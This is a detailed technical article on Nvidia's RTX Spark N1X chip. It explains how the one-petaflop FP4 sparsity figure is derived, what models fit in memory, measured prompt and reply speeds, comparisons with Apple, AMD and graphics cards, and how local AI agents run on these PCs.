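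Windows was the harder change because Qualcomm had made all the Arm processors for Windows 11 until RTX Spark. Nvidia needed new drivers, and Microsoft had to adapt Windows to another company's hardware. According to heise online's sources, the first version of the GB10 chip could output only one screen resolution, and correcting the design took months. RTX Spark came out a year after the DGX Spark, so its buyers are getting hardware that developers have already used heavily, running much newer software.

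## What does one petaflop of AI performance mean?

Nvidia advertises one petaflop of AI performance for RTX Spark, which means a thousand trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. This is a theoretical maximum for the 20-core N1X. It counts each multiplication and addition as a separate operation, and it assumes that half of an AI model's weights are zero, so the chip can skip them. Most models don't meet that condition, so the maximum for them is about half a petaflop.

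### Is the footnote missing?

Nvidia lists "up to 1 PFLOP" in its DGX Spark specifications, with the footnote "Theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature." TOPS are trillions of operations a second, and sparsity means skipping zeros. A reply in the *1PFLOP* thread on Nvidia's developer forum gives the same explanation.

Nvidia discloses less about RTX Spark. Its product page specifies FP4 but doesn't appear to mention sparsity. The June press release says "up to 1 petaflop of AI compute" without giving a number format, and the September blog post refers only to a "1 Petaflop RTX Blackwell GPU". The figure must still include sparsity, because the N1X would need an impossibly high clock speed to reach a petaflop without it.

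### What four bits can hold

An FP4 number has one bit for its sign, two for its exponent and one for its fraction, according to *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025). It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. That makes 15 values from 16 codes, because two of the codes represent zero.

Most weights in a model are small fractions, which would nearly all round to zero on this scale. NVFP4 therefore divides them into groups of 16 and stores an 8-bit scale factor for each group. The software usually chooses the factor so that the largest weight in the group lands near 6. Suppose that four of the weights in a group are those below, and that 0.30 is the largest of the 16. The scale factor is then 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05:

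| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Nearest FP4 value | Multiplied by 0.05 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| −0.03 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.025 |

Two of the four weights end up wrong by a sixth. A language model can often tolerate this because each of its results is a sum of many products, and the errors partly cancel.

A single very large weight causes more error. If the largest weight in the group were 3 instead of 0.30, the scale factor would be 0.5 and the other three weights in the table would round to zero. Small groups limit how many weights one outlier can affect. MXFP4, another 4-bit format that Blackwell supports, uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors, so it tends to lose more accuracy.

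NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 4.5 bits. A model with 120 billion parameters would take 67.5 GB if all of them were in NVFP4, compared with 60 GB for a plain 4-bit version.

Nvidia says in an article for developers that NVFP4 is nearly as accurate as FP8, an 8-bit format, often with a difference of less than about 1%. This is encouraging, but Nvidia sells the hardware, and "often" means that some models may do worse. The comparison also excludes any accuracy a model has already lost in going from 16 bits to 8.

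Some other calculations tolerate much less rounding. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgement in humanitarian aid, ran part of its model on a GB10 in full 32-bit precision and again in TF32, which keeps 19 of the 32 bits. The 32-bit results matched the reference exactly, but only 51.4% of the 100,000 rows of TF32 results came within 0.001 of it, which failed the study's accuracy check. TF32 is far more precise than FP4, so a program that needs exact answers will get little from the petaflop.

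### Why most models can't use sparsity

Nvidia's Tensor Cores can skip zeros only if they follow a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip stores the other two weights with their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs. It therefore does half the multiplications and can finish in half the time.

Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. It labels these figures "effective" in its document on the design of the RTX Blackwell graphics cards. An N1X rated at one petaflop would actually carry out about 500 trillion operations a second.

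A trained model rarely has zeros in this pattern, so developers have to add them. A simple method is to delete the two weights closest to zero in every four (0.07 and −0.03 in the table). Deleting a weight removes its contribution entirely, whereas rounding leaves it roughly right. The model then usually needs more training to recover, which takes data and computing power that most people who download models don't have. Developers mostly use quantization alone, since it saves more memory and is much easier to do well.

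Chipmakers call the speed without this shortcut the "dense" rate. Mixture-of-experts models normally run at this rate too, even though they aren't called "dense" models, because the weights they use for each token are ordinary matrices without the 2:4 pattern.

### Rebuilding the number

A GPU's peak speed comes from a short formula, which *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) applies to Nvidia's data-centre chips:

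**peak = blocks × operations per block per clock cycle × clock speed**

The blocks are the streaming multiprocessors, and the 20-core N1X has 48 of them. Nvidia doesn't list the number of operations per block for the N1X, but it can be worked out from the GeForce RTX 5070, which also has 48 blocks. Nvidia rates that card at 987.8 trillion FP4 operations a second with sparsity, at a clock speed of 2.512 GHz:

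**987.8 trillion ÷ (48 × 2.512 billion) = about 8,192 operations per block per cycle**

The calculation gives 8,192 operations per cycle for each block with sparsity. That is exactly 2^13, and chip designers tend to use powers of two, which suggests that the calculation is right. Each block has four Tensor Cores, so each Tensor Core does 2,048 operations per cycle with sparsity and 1,024 without.

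Assuming the N1X's blocks work at the same rate, the clock speed it needs for one petaflop is:

**1,000 trillion ÷ (48 × 8,192) = about 2.54 GHz**

This fits well with the clock of about 2.5 GHz implied by Nvidia's figure for the GB10's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Without sparsity, the chip would have to run at 5.09 GHz to reach a petaflop. The GB10's reported maximum GPU clock is 3 GHz, so Nvidia can't have meant dense performance.

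The 18-core version has 40 blocks. At 2.54 GHz, its peak is 833 trillion operations a second with sparsity, or 417 trillion without. To reach a petaflop, it would need to run at 3.05 GHz, slightly above the GB10's maximum. On its product page, Nvidia advertises "up to" one petaflop for RTX Spark as a whole and gives no separate figure for the smaller version.

Clock speed matters as much as the number of blocks, and a laptop may not be able to hold 2.54 GHz during heavy AI work. The table shows what the formula gives at that speed and at 2 GHz, in trillions of FP4 operations a second:

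| | 20-core N1X | 18-core N1X |
|---|---|---|
| 2.54 GHz, with sparsity | 1,000 | 833 |
| 2.54 GHz, dense | 500 | 417 |
| 2 GHz, with sparsity | 786 | 655 |
| 2 GHz, dense | 393 | 328 |

The larger chip running at 2 GHz is slower than the smaller one running at full speed. Cooling could therefore affect performance more than core count does between two laptops that are both advertised at one petaflop.

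The clock speed in a specification may also be the wrong one to use. On the H100, an older data-centre GPU, the Tensor Cores reach only 1.83 GHz in formats of 16 bits or fewer, although the rest of each block can run at 1.98 GHz. Nvidia hasn't said whether the N1X has a similar limit.

### What tests have measured

The most direct tests of the petaflop used the closely related GB10. *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, a developer's post on Nvidia's forum, presents a small program that runs one multiplication after another on the Tensor Cores. The program keeps all the numbers in registers, the tiny stores inside each block, so the chip never waits for memory.

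The developer's DGX Spark reached about 511 trillion operations a second without sparsity and between 1,014 and 1,022 trillion with it. Other users ran the program on versions of the machine from ASUS, HP, Lenovo and Nvidia, and got between 973 and 1,008 trillion with sparsity. The GB10's Tensor Cores can therefore reach the advertised rate.

One user limited an ASUS machine's GPU to 1.99 GHz and measured 780 trillion operations per second. The formula predicts 782 trillion at that speed, so it should also give a good estimate for a laptop whose clock speed is known.

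In the forum thread *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark*, another program, *mmapeak*, measured a lower dense FP4 speed of 427 trillion operations per second, running each test for about three seconds. That result would fit a clock of about 2.2 GHz, so the chip may have slowed down, but the thread doesn't give the clock speed. The program also measured 16-bit arithmetic running as fast as 8-bit, which looks wrong because Nvidia rates 16-bit at half the speed of 8-bit on the RTX 5070.

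Real matrix multiplications are slower because the chip has to fetch the numbers from memory. With CUTLASS, Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication, the developer of the first program got about 375 trillion dense FP4 operations a second at a favourable matrix size. That is three quarters of the dense peak and a little over a third of the advertised petaflop. Very large matrices also made the machine hot enough to slow down.

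The developer attributes the gap to memory bandwidth, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Reading both matrices once and writing a 16-bit result moves roughly 160 MB, which takes about 0.6 milliseconds at the DGX Spark's 273 GB a second, but the multiplication took about 1.3 milliseconds. The chip may have had to read some of the data more than once, and the software may not have kept the Tensor Cores fully busy.

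Software can easily lose half the speed by using the wrong instruction. One Blackwell instruction packs two FP4 numbers into each byte, and another puts only one in each byte. The second reached only 256 trillion dense operations a second in the developer's test. Nvidia acknowledged in *NVFP4 Performance Update* that it was still improving NVFP4 support for the GB10 in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and that the gain would vary by model.

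*AllotNet* also timed the GB10 in more precise formats, on ordinary matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers. It measured 34.1 trillion operations a second in TF32 and 19.7 trillion in full 32-bit arithmetic. The chip can reach a petaflop under the right conditions, but the 32-bit result is about a fiftieth of that.

| GB10 test | Format | Trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Cores alone, with sparsity | NVFP4 | 973 to 1,022 |
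| Tensor Cores alone, dense | NVFP4 | 486 to 511 |
| *mmapeak*, dense | NVFP4 | 427 |
| CUTLASS matrix multiplication, dense | NVFP4 | About 375 |
| *AllotNet* matrix multiplication | TF32 | 34.1 |
| *AllotNet* matrix multiplication | 32-bit | 19.7 |

The N1X has to do about 1,700 operations for every byte it reads from memory to keep its Tensor Cores busy at the dense rate. It can do this with a long prompt because it uses each weight for many tokens at once. Writing a reply to one person takes only about four operations per byte, according to the forum post.

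### Comparing the petaflop with other chips

A petaflop can mean very different amounts of computing power. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* calculates a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for the H100, almost the same as Nvidia's figure for RTX Spark. But the H100 does this with 16-bit numbers and without sparsity. Nvidia's ratings for the RTX 5070 show how much the format changes the result:

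| Format on the RTX 5070 | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 493.9 | 987.8 |
| FP8 | 246.9 | 493.9 |
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) | 246.9 | 493.9 |
| FP16 | 123.5 | 246.9 |
| TF32 | 30.9 | 61.7 |

All the figures are in trillions of operations a second. At 16 bits without sparsity, the H100 is eight times as fast as the RTX 5070, although "one petaflop" could describe both.

The table's FP8 and FP16 figures are also best cases. Tensor Cores multiply numbers and add up the products in a wider format, and the RTX 5070 runs at half the listed speed in FP8 and FP16 if those totals need 32 bits. In the *mmapeak* test, the GB10 reached 214 trillion operations per second in FP8 with both 16-bit and 32-bit totals. It may therefore lack the RTX 5070's restriction, but it isn't clear whether the N1X does too.

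Makers of PC chips usually rate their NPUs in INT8 operations, often without sparsity. If the N1X handles INT8 as the RTX 5070 does, its rating on that basis is about 250 TOPS, compared with the 1,000 advertised for RTX Spark. That is two and a half times the rating of a rival chip with 100 INT8 TOPS without sparsity, rather than ten times.

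## Which AI models can it run, and how fast?

An RTX Spark PC with 128 GB of memory can run a 120-billion-parameter model, as Nvidia promises, and one with 32 GB can run a capable 27-billion-parameter model. Speed depends less on a model's total size than on how much of it the chip reads for each token. In tests by StorageReview, two RTX Spark desktops generated about 13 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model, roughly twice as fast as most people read.

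### What fits in memory

Nvidia's claim is easiest to check with GPT-OSS 120B, which has 117 billion parameters. In *Does the code compile?*, Ivanov (2026) lists the model's file size as 65 GB and ran it on an ASUS desktop with the GB10 chip and 128 GB of memory.

The conversation needs memory too, because the KV cache grows with every token. GPT-OSS 120B has 36 layers, but only 18 of them store data about the whole conversation. The others cover just the last 128 tokens. Each of the 18 layers stores 1,024 numbers per token, at two bytes each:

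**18 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = about 37 KB per token**

The model supports conversations of up to about 131,000 tokens, so the cache can reach 4.8 GB. The weights and cache together take up about 70 GB. Nvidia's claim therefore holds on a 128 GB machine, which has 58 GB left for Windows and other programs.

ASUS says its laptops can handle 120-billion-parameter models with up to a million tokens of context, according to TweakTown. At 37 KB per token, the cache would take 37 GB, bringing the total to about 102 GB. That is less than 128 GB, but GPT-OSS 120B doesn't support conversations that long. Many other models store more data per token, so ASUS's claim is realistic only for a model with an unusually compact cache.

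Models may not be able to use all of the physical memory, because Windows sets aside only part of it for the GPU. On a ProArt P16 with 64 GB, Jon Peddie Research's *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia's RTX Spark* (2026) found 31.8 GB reserved for graphics at the recommended setting. This looks like the split heise online described on AMD's chip in 2025. The owner can change the setting with a slider, and Windows normally lets a GPU borrow some ordinary memory as well. TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026), a summary of the first German reviews, gives up to 96 GB for local AI, presumably the most a 128 GB machine can give the GPU. That is plenty for GPT-OSS 120B but too little for ASUS's million tokens.

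The table assumes that Windows and a few open programs need 8 GB:

| PC's memory | Left for the model and its cache | Example of what fits |
|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 16 GB | Qwen3 14B at 4 bits (about 8 GB) |
| 32 GB | 24 GB | Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits (17 to 18 GB) |
| 64 GB | 56 GB | A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (35 GB), or Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits (27 GB) |
| 128 GB | 120 GB, or 96 GB if TweakPC's figure is the limit | GPT-OSS 120B (65 GB) |

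The Qwen3.8-27B file is larger than the 13.5 GB the formula gives because Ivanov used Q4_K_M, a common format that keeps some parameters at more than four bits and averages about five. On a 24 GB machine, the owner would have to choose a smaller model or a version with about three bits per parameter, which loses more accuracy. A 32 GB machine has enough memory in total, but if Windows reserved half of it for graphics, the owner would probably have to raise that share first.

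A 64 GB machine can't hold GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights alone are slightly larger than the machine's memory. But more memory doesn't speed up models that already fit. According to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026), StorageReview compared the 64 GB and 128 GB versions of a Dell desktop with the GB10 and found no difference in speed until the 64 GB version ran out of memory at 58.8 GB.

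At 4 bits, DeepSeek v4 Flash takes 142 GB, too much for any of these machines. Tom's Hardware's *Local AI clustering with Dell's Pro Max GB10* (2026) describes a linked pair of GB10 desktops, which has 256 GB between its two machines. Ivanov got the model onto one machine by using a much more heavily compressed version of 91 GB:

**91 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 284 billion parameters = about 2.6 bits per parameter**

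The same file might barely fit on a 128 GB RTX Spark PC. If the GPU can use only 96 GB, 5 GB would be left for the cache.

### How fast it reads a prompt

Prefill speed depends mainly on arithmetic, because the chip uses each weight for many prompt tokens at once. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so:

**prompt tokens a second ≤ operations a second ÷ (2 × parameters used per token)**

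At its dense peak of 500 trillion FP4 operations a second, the N1X could process at most about 9,300 tokens a second with a dense 27-billion-parameter model.

Real software falls well short of this. Nvidia has published speeds for the DGX Spark with a 2,048-token prompt and a 128-token reply, for one user:

| Model | Format | Prompt tokens a second | Reply tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NVFP4 | 10,257 | 39 |
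| Qwen3 14B | NVFP4 | 5,929 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | MXFP4 | 3,670 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MXFP4 | 1,725 | 55 |

Reading the prompt works out to about 166 trillion operations a second for Qwen3 14B and 164 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a third of the dense peak and a sixth of the advertised petaflop. Since these are the manufacturer's own results, most users probably won't do better with the same software.

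GPT-OSS 120B is six times slower than Llama, although by the formula it should be faster, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. Different tokens in the prompt need different parts of the model, so the chip has to load most of the 117 billion parameters but uses each one for only a few tokens. Nvidia also ran the two GPT-OSS models with different software from the other two models, which may explain some of the gap.

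For an ordinary question, prefill is too short to matter. GPT-OSS 120B takes 1.2 seconds to read 2,048 tokens at Nvidia's speed. A 100,000-token document, about the length of a novel, would take at least 58 seconds, and longer in practice, because the model compares each new token with those before it, so later tokens take more work. A laptop that has to run its GPU below full speed will take longer still.

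### How fast it writes a reply

During decode, the chip has to go through the weights again for every token, and the Tensor Cores mostly wait for data. This sets a simple limit:

**tokens a second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

A dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has 13.5 GB of weights, and the N1X can read about 300 GB a second:

**300 ÷ 13.5 = about 22 tokens a second**

The limit for some other models is:

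| Model | Read per token | Limit at 300 GB a second |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 27 billion, 16 bits | 54 GB | 6 |
| Dense, 27 billion, 8 bits | 27 GB | 11 |
| Dense, 27 billion, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 22 |
| Dense, 70 billion, 4 bits | 35 GB | 9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, 4 bits | 2.55 GB | 118 |

Mixture-of-experts models suit RTX Spark well because the chip reads only some of their parameters for each token. For GPT-OSS 120B it reads about one in 23, so the model has the highest speed limit in the table despite being by far the largest. A dense model of the same size would be limited to about 5 tokens a second.

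No program reaches the limit. In Nvidia's own DGX Spark results, GPT-OSS 120B generated 55 tokens a second, about half the limit set by that machine's memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second. Developers often leave some parameters at higher precision, so the chip has more bytes to read, and it also loses a little time between layers.

Replies also slow down as a conversation gets longer, because the chip reads the KV cache as well as the weights for every token. At GPT-OSS 120B's maximum context of about 131,000 tokens, the cache adds 4.8 GB to the 2.55 GB of weights the chip reads for each token, and the limit falls from 118 to about 41 tokens a second. A benchmark with a short prompt will therefore overstate the speed for anyone who works with long documents or large programs.

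### Getting more than one token from each pass

The formula gives the maximum number of times per second the chip can read the weights, so software can exceed that speed by producing several tokens per read. Speculative decoding does this with a small, fast draft model that guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps only those before the first mistake. Checking takes more arithmetic than generating one token, but the Tensor Cores that do it would otherwise be idle. Done properly, this doesn't make the replies worse, because the main model must accept every token.

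Suppose the draft model guesses three tokens and each has a 70% chance of being right. The main model always adds one token of its own, so the average for each pass is:

**1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ = about 2.5 tokens**

The 27-billion-parameter model could then reach about 56 tokens a second instead of 22, not counting the time spent drafting and checking. The speedup is largest for predictable text, such as computer code, because more of the guesses are right.

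In June, Nvidia reported that this method and other improvements had made Qwen 3.6 27B up to twice as fast in llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally. Qwen 3.6 35B, a mixture-of-experts model, ran up to 1.6 times as fast. Its gain is probably smaller because the guessed tokens need different experts, so the chip has to read more weights to check them. Nvidia measured both on a GeForce RTX 5090, which is much faster than the N1X's GPU.

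A computer can also process several requests at once, using each weight for all of them. This raises the total speed but doesn't make any single reply faster. LMSYS (2025) tested the DGX Spark and concluded that it did best with smaller models and batches of requests. LMSYS considered very large models, such as GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.1 70B, more suitable for experiments on that machine than for a service people rely on.

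### What independent testers measured

StorageReview ran Qwen3.8-27B on two RTX Spark desktops in November, with Windows 11 and llama.cpp. Ivanov tested five models in October on the GB10 with 128 GB of memory. The speeds below are for one request at a time:

| Model | Machine | Format and software | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | ASUS ProArt GR1X (RTX Spark) | Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 13.1 |
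| Qwen3.8-27B | MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ (RTX Spark) | Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Dell desktop (GB10, 64 GB) | Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ASUS Ascent GX10 (GB10) | Q4_K_M, Ollama | 31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | ASUS Ascent GX10 (GB10) | MXFP4, Ollama | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | ASUS Ascent GX10 (GB10) | About 2.6 bits, llama.cpp | 20 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | ASUS Ascent GX10 (GB10) | 4-bit, Ollama | 86 |
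| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | ASUS Ascent GX10 (GB10) | 6-bit, llama.cpp | 95 |

The two RTX Spark desktops performed almost identically, as expected with the same chip and memory. With an 18 GB file, memory bandwidth of 300 GB a second limits them to about 17 tokens a second, and they reached nearly 80% of that. They were 19% faster than the Dell, though their memory should be only about 10% faster. However, the tests weren't quite alike, because the Dell ran Linux with an 8,192-token prompt, while Voltgrid News reports that StorageReview didn't state the prompt length for the Windows machines.

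Ivanov's 31 tokens a second for the same model is nearly three times the Dell's speed on the same chip, and twice what the simple limit allows for a GB10. Speculative decoding probably explains the difference. Ivanov doesn't mention it for this model, but Nvidia announced in September that Ollama, an app for downloading and running models, would benefit from its latest llama.cpp improvements, which include better speculative decoding. If so, an RTX Spark PC should also reach about 30 tokens a second with the right software, and StorageReview's 13 without it.

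Software can make a large difference in other cases too. Nvidia reported in June that, with new software, a new NVFP4 version of Qwen 3.6 35B ran 2.6 times as fast on a DGX Spark as an earlier NVFP4 version. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found "severe" software bottlenecks even on graphics cards with enough memory. But not every program keeps getting faster. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) measured 41 tokens a second for GPT-OSS 120B in Ollama on a DGX Spark, about the same as Ivanov's result a year later. A 128 GB RTX Spark PC should be about as fast, or up to 10% faster.

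With eight requests at once, the ASUS GR1X's total output rose from 13.1 to 40.0 tokens a second. Each request got about 5 tokens a second, close to reading speed. That would be slow for someone waiting for a long answer, but it could suit an AI agent that runs several parts of a job at once in the background.

All of these machines are desktops. A laptop with the 20-core N1X should write replies at a similar speed if its memory runs at the same rate. Reviewers of the laptops were impressed with their local AI, including Tom's Hardware, which tested a top-end model in *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*. Killian (2026), in *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*, called HP's laptop "excellent" at running AI locally, and Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, described the chip's AI performance as "class-leading". Whether it leads depends on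 which laptops it is compared with, because a thick laptop with a separate graphics card can be faster with any model small enough to fit in the card's memory.

MLPerf Client v2.0, a standard test from the industry group MLCommons, would make such comparisons easier. It now covers image generation and agents as well as language models. Nvidia helped develop the test and announced it in the same September post that gave the RTX Spark's launch month, but the post included no RTX Spark scores.

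### Images and video

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine the whole picture over a series of steps. Each step uses the same weights for every part of the picture, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads, much as it does when processing a prompt. Image generation therefore suits RTX Spark better than decode does and benefits more from a desktop's higher power limit.

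In *I tested NVIDIA's RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, Hunt and Bowden (2026) found that AI image generation was nearly 22% faster on the ProArt GR1X than on a laptop, which they attribute to the mini PC's higher power and better cooling. The desktop limit of 140 W is 75% above the highest laptop limit of 80 W, so the extra speed uses a lot of electricity. In *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, Bithrey (2026) found that the GR1X's graphics were faster than those of any RTX Spark laptop.

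Memory is rarely a problem for the smaller image models. ASUS installs one of them, FLUX.2 Klein 4B, on its ProArt laptops. The model's 4 billion parameters take only about 2 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia says NVFP4 and its own software make it up to 2.5 times as fast. Nvidia also advertises a "560% memory reduction", which is impossible as written because a reduction can't exceed 100%. It may mean that the original needed 5.6 times as much memory.

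Video takes far more work because the model has to produce many frames that match one another. Nvidia's researchers helped make FastH3, a version of the video model MiniMax-H3 that saves time by using only four steps. The company reports that it is seven times as fast as the original. In September, Nvidia promised versions tuned for its graphics cards and the DGX Spark "soon", but did not mention RTX Spark.

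Another way is to generate fewer frames. According to Nvidia, AI video models typically produce 15 to 20 frames a second, which looks jerky. Its RTX Video Frame Generation tool can double or quadruple the frame rate by adding frames in between. The added frames are estimates, so fast or complicated movement is more likely to look wrong.

### Compared with a Mac, an AMD chip or a graphics card

Apple's Max chips have faster memory than the N1X. At the M4 Max's 546 GB a second, the limit for a dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is about 40 tokens a second, compared with 22 on the N1X. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* therefore expected Apple's Mac Studio desktop to generate text faster than the DGX Spark. But in *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080*, the Mac Studio started at 34 tokens a second with GPT-OSS 120B, slower than the DGX Spark's 41, and fell to 6 in one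 test as the context grew. Reading a longer cache wouldn't normally slow it that much, so the software or its settings may be part of the cause. Apple has since released the M5 Max, which is included in a newer comparison, *AMD Strix Halo vs DGX Spark vs Mac Studio M5* (Aleinikov, 2026).

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, also known as Strix Halo, is the N1X's closest rival in design. Tom's Hardware compared it with the DGX Spark by having both write 4,096 tokens with a GPT-OSS model. The two machines used about the same energy when the conversation was empty. At the longest contexts, the AMD machine took twice as long and used twice the energy per token. The two are therefore similar for short chats, but the Nvidia chip has a clear advantage with long documents or large codebases.

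AMD has the advantage in memory capacity. Desktops with its newer Gorgon Halo chips already offer 192 GB, according to *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field* (Amir, 2026). One of these desktops can hold the 4-bit version of DeepSeek v4 Flash, for which Nvidia recommends two DGX Sparks.

A separate graphics card is usually the fastest option for a model that fits in its memory. A desktop GeForce RTX 5070 has 672 GB a second of memory bandwidth, more than twice the N1X's, but its 12 GB of memory isn't enough for Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits. StorageReview also tested Corsair's FlexPrime V20C, a desktop with an Intel Arc Pro B70 card that has 608 GB a second of bandwidth. The Corsair generated 19.8 tokens a second with Qwen3.8-27B, about 50% more than the ASUS GR1X. With eight requests at once, the ASUS was faster, generating a total of 40.0 tokens a second compared with the Corsair's 35.4.

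A graphics card loses this advantage when a model is too big for its memory. On a computer with a GeForce RTX 4080, Ollama had to run 78% of GPT-OSS 120B on the CPU and its slower memory, and generated 12 tokens a second, less than a third of the DGX Spark's speed. The same problem affects gaming laptops, whose graphics cards have far less memory than a 128 GB RTX Spark PC. A gaming laptop would give faster replies to someone who mostly uses models of up to about 14 billion parameters, but RTX Spark makes more sense for larger models, especially mixtures of experts.

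### How good are the models that fit?

A fast model is of little use if its answers are wrong. Ivanov gave the five models short programming tasks in six languages and frameworks, and ran hidden tests to check whether the code worked. Each model first tried six tasks five times, and later a larger set of 36 tasks once:

| Model | Six tasks, five times each | 36 tasks, once | Average time to a working answer (first set) |
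|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 of 30 | 28 of 36 | 57 seconds |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 26 of 30 | 30 of 36 | 27 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25 of 30 | 27 of 36 | 169 seconds |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17 of 30 | 20 of 36 | 24 seconds |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 15 of 30 | 17 of 36 | 34 seconds |

The two models that wrote fastest came last in both sets. Qwen3.8-27B did about as well as GPT-OSS 120B with a file less than a third of the size, so code from a 32 GB machine isn't necessarily much worse than code from a 128 GB one. The top three differed only slightly, and their order changed between the two sets, so the results don't establish which is best.

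Tokens per second is also a poor guide to how long an answer takes, because many models write out their reasoning before they reply, sometimes at length. In an earlier trial, DeepSeek V4 Flash produced about 11,000 tokens of reasoning for one small function, which took 11 minutes at 17 tokens a second. When Ivanov limited the reasoning to 2,048 tokens, the model finished four times as fast, but its code no longer compiled. The heavy compression may also have made the model worse, but Ivanov had no uncompressed version to compare it with.

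Ivanov didn't give the tasks to a cloud model, so these results don't measure the gap between local models and the leading commercial ones. The tasks were also short, and a model that can write a single function may still fail at changing a large program, where it has to keep track of many files at once.

A gap is likely because a data centre can spread a model over many chips, which lets it run models far too large for 128 GB and compress them less. Many of the best commercial models also aren't available for download. IDC's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Are Betting the Future of the PC Is Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models make local AI credible for the next year or two. After that, IDC thinks the bet will succeed only if the companies behind the best models change how they do business.

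## How do AI agents run on these PCs, and what limits them?

An AI agent on an RTX Spark PC is a program that sends a language model a description of a task, carries out the action in the model's reply, and repeats this until the task is finished. The model can run on the same PC, and new security features in Windows can restrict the agent to certain files and websites. But these features can't prevent mistakes in actions the agent is allowed to take, so an agent with permission to delete email could still delete the wrong message.

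### Sorting a mailbox

In September, Nvidia gave the example of a "Sunday Reset", in which the user tells a program called Hermes Agent to go through a cluttered inbox and work out what needs attention now, what can wait and what to skip. Nvidia doesn't describe the steps, but most agents work in roughly the same way.

The request goes to the agent program, which adds its standing instructions and a list of its tools, such as one for fetching messages and one for labelling them. It passes all of this to a model server, software such as llama.cpp or Ollama that keeps the model in memory and returns its output.

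The model can only produce text. Its first output might be a request for the 50 newest messages, in a fixed format that the agent program recognises. The program connects to the mail account, downloads the messages and sends their text to the model. The next output might be a list of labels, which the program applies in the account. The text the model processes usually grows with each round, so a long job needs more and more memory for the KV cache.

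In any of these rounds, the software may use a cloud model instead of the local one. Perplexity's Portable Computer asks for permission before it sends anything to the cloud, while Nvidia's OpenShell makes the choice using privacy rules the user has set in advance. Microsoft's Copilot assistant will also divide work between the PC and the cloud, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), but in October that feature was still months away.

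The local model's speed limits how much mail an agent can process. Writing 50 tokens about each of 200 messages, or 10,000 tokens in all, would take about 13 minutes at the 13.1 tokens a second that StorageReview measured for Qwen3.8-27B on an ASUS desktop. Hermes can split a job among several subagents, and the same desktop wrote 40 tokens a second in total with eight requests at once, which would cut the time to about four minutes. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each message, the job would take nearly an hour and a half even at that faster rate.

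### The agents Nvidia promotes

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a general-purpose agent that remembers information between sessions and creates reusable "skills" from completed tasks. Its Windows version has had one-click setup for local models since September. The program detects the Nvidia GPU, chooses a suitable model and runs it in a built-in copy of llama.cpp, so the owner doesn't need to understand quantization.

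OpenClaw is an open-source agent with more than 380,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. Nvidia calls it the largest AI project there. Users write many of its tools and skills. Nvidia and Microsoft helped its developers make a Windows app that simplifies setting up a local model.

Portable Computer, Perplexity's agent, can do a whole job locally without using the customer's credits, or pass difficult parts to one of more than 15 cloud models. Nvidia suggests having it look for avoidable fees in two years of brokerage summaries and tax returns, which many people wouldn't want to upload. Perplexity released it for Linux in August, and in September Nvidia promised Windows support "soon". Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* shows it running on Windows, but doesn't make clear whether customers can get that version yet.

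Nvidia gives a minimum of 24 GB of VRAM for Portable Computer and for OpenClaw's simplified setup. VRAM is a graphics card's own memory. RTX Spark uses unified memory instead, and Nvidia doesn't explain how the minimum applies to it. The amount is reasonable, since Qwen3.8-27B takes 17 to 18 GB at 4 bits and an agent needs a fairly large cache on top of that.

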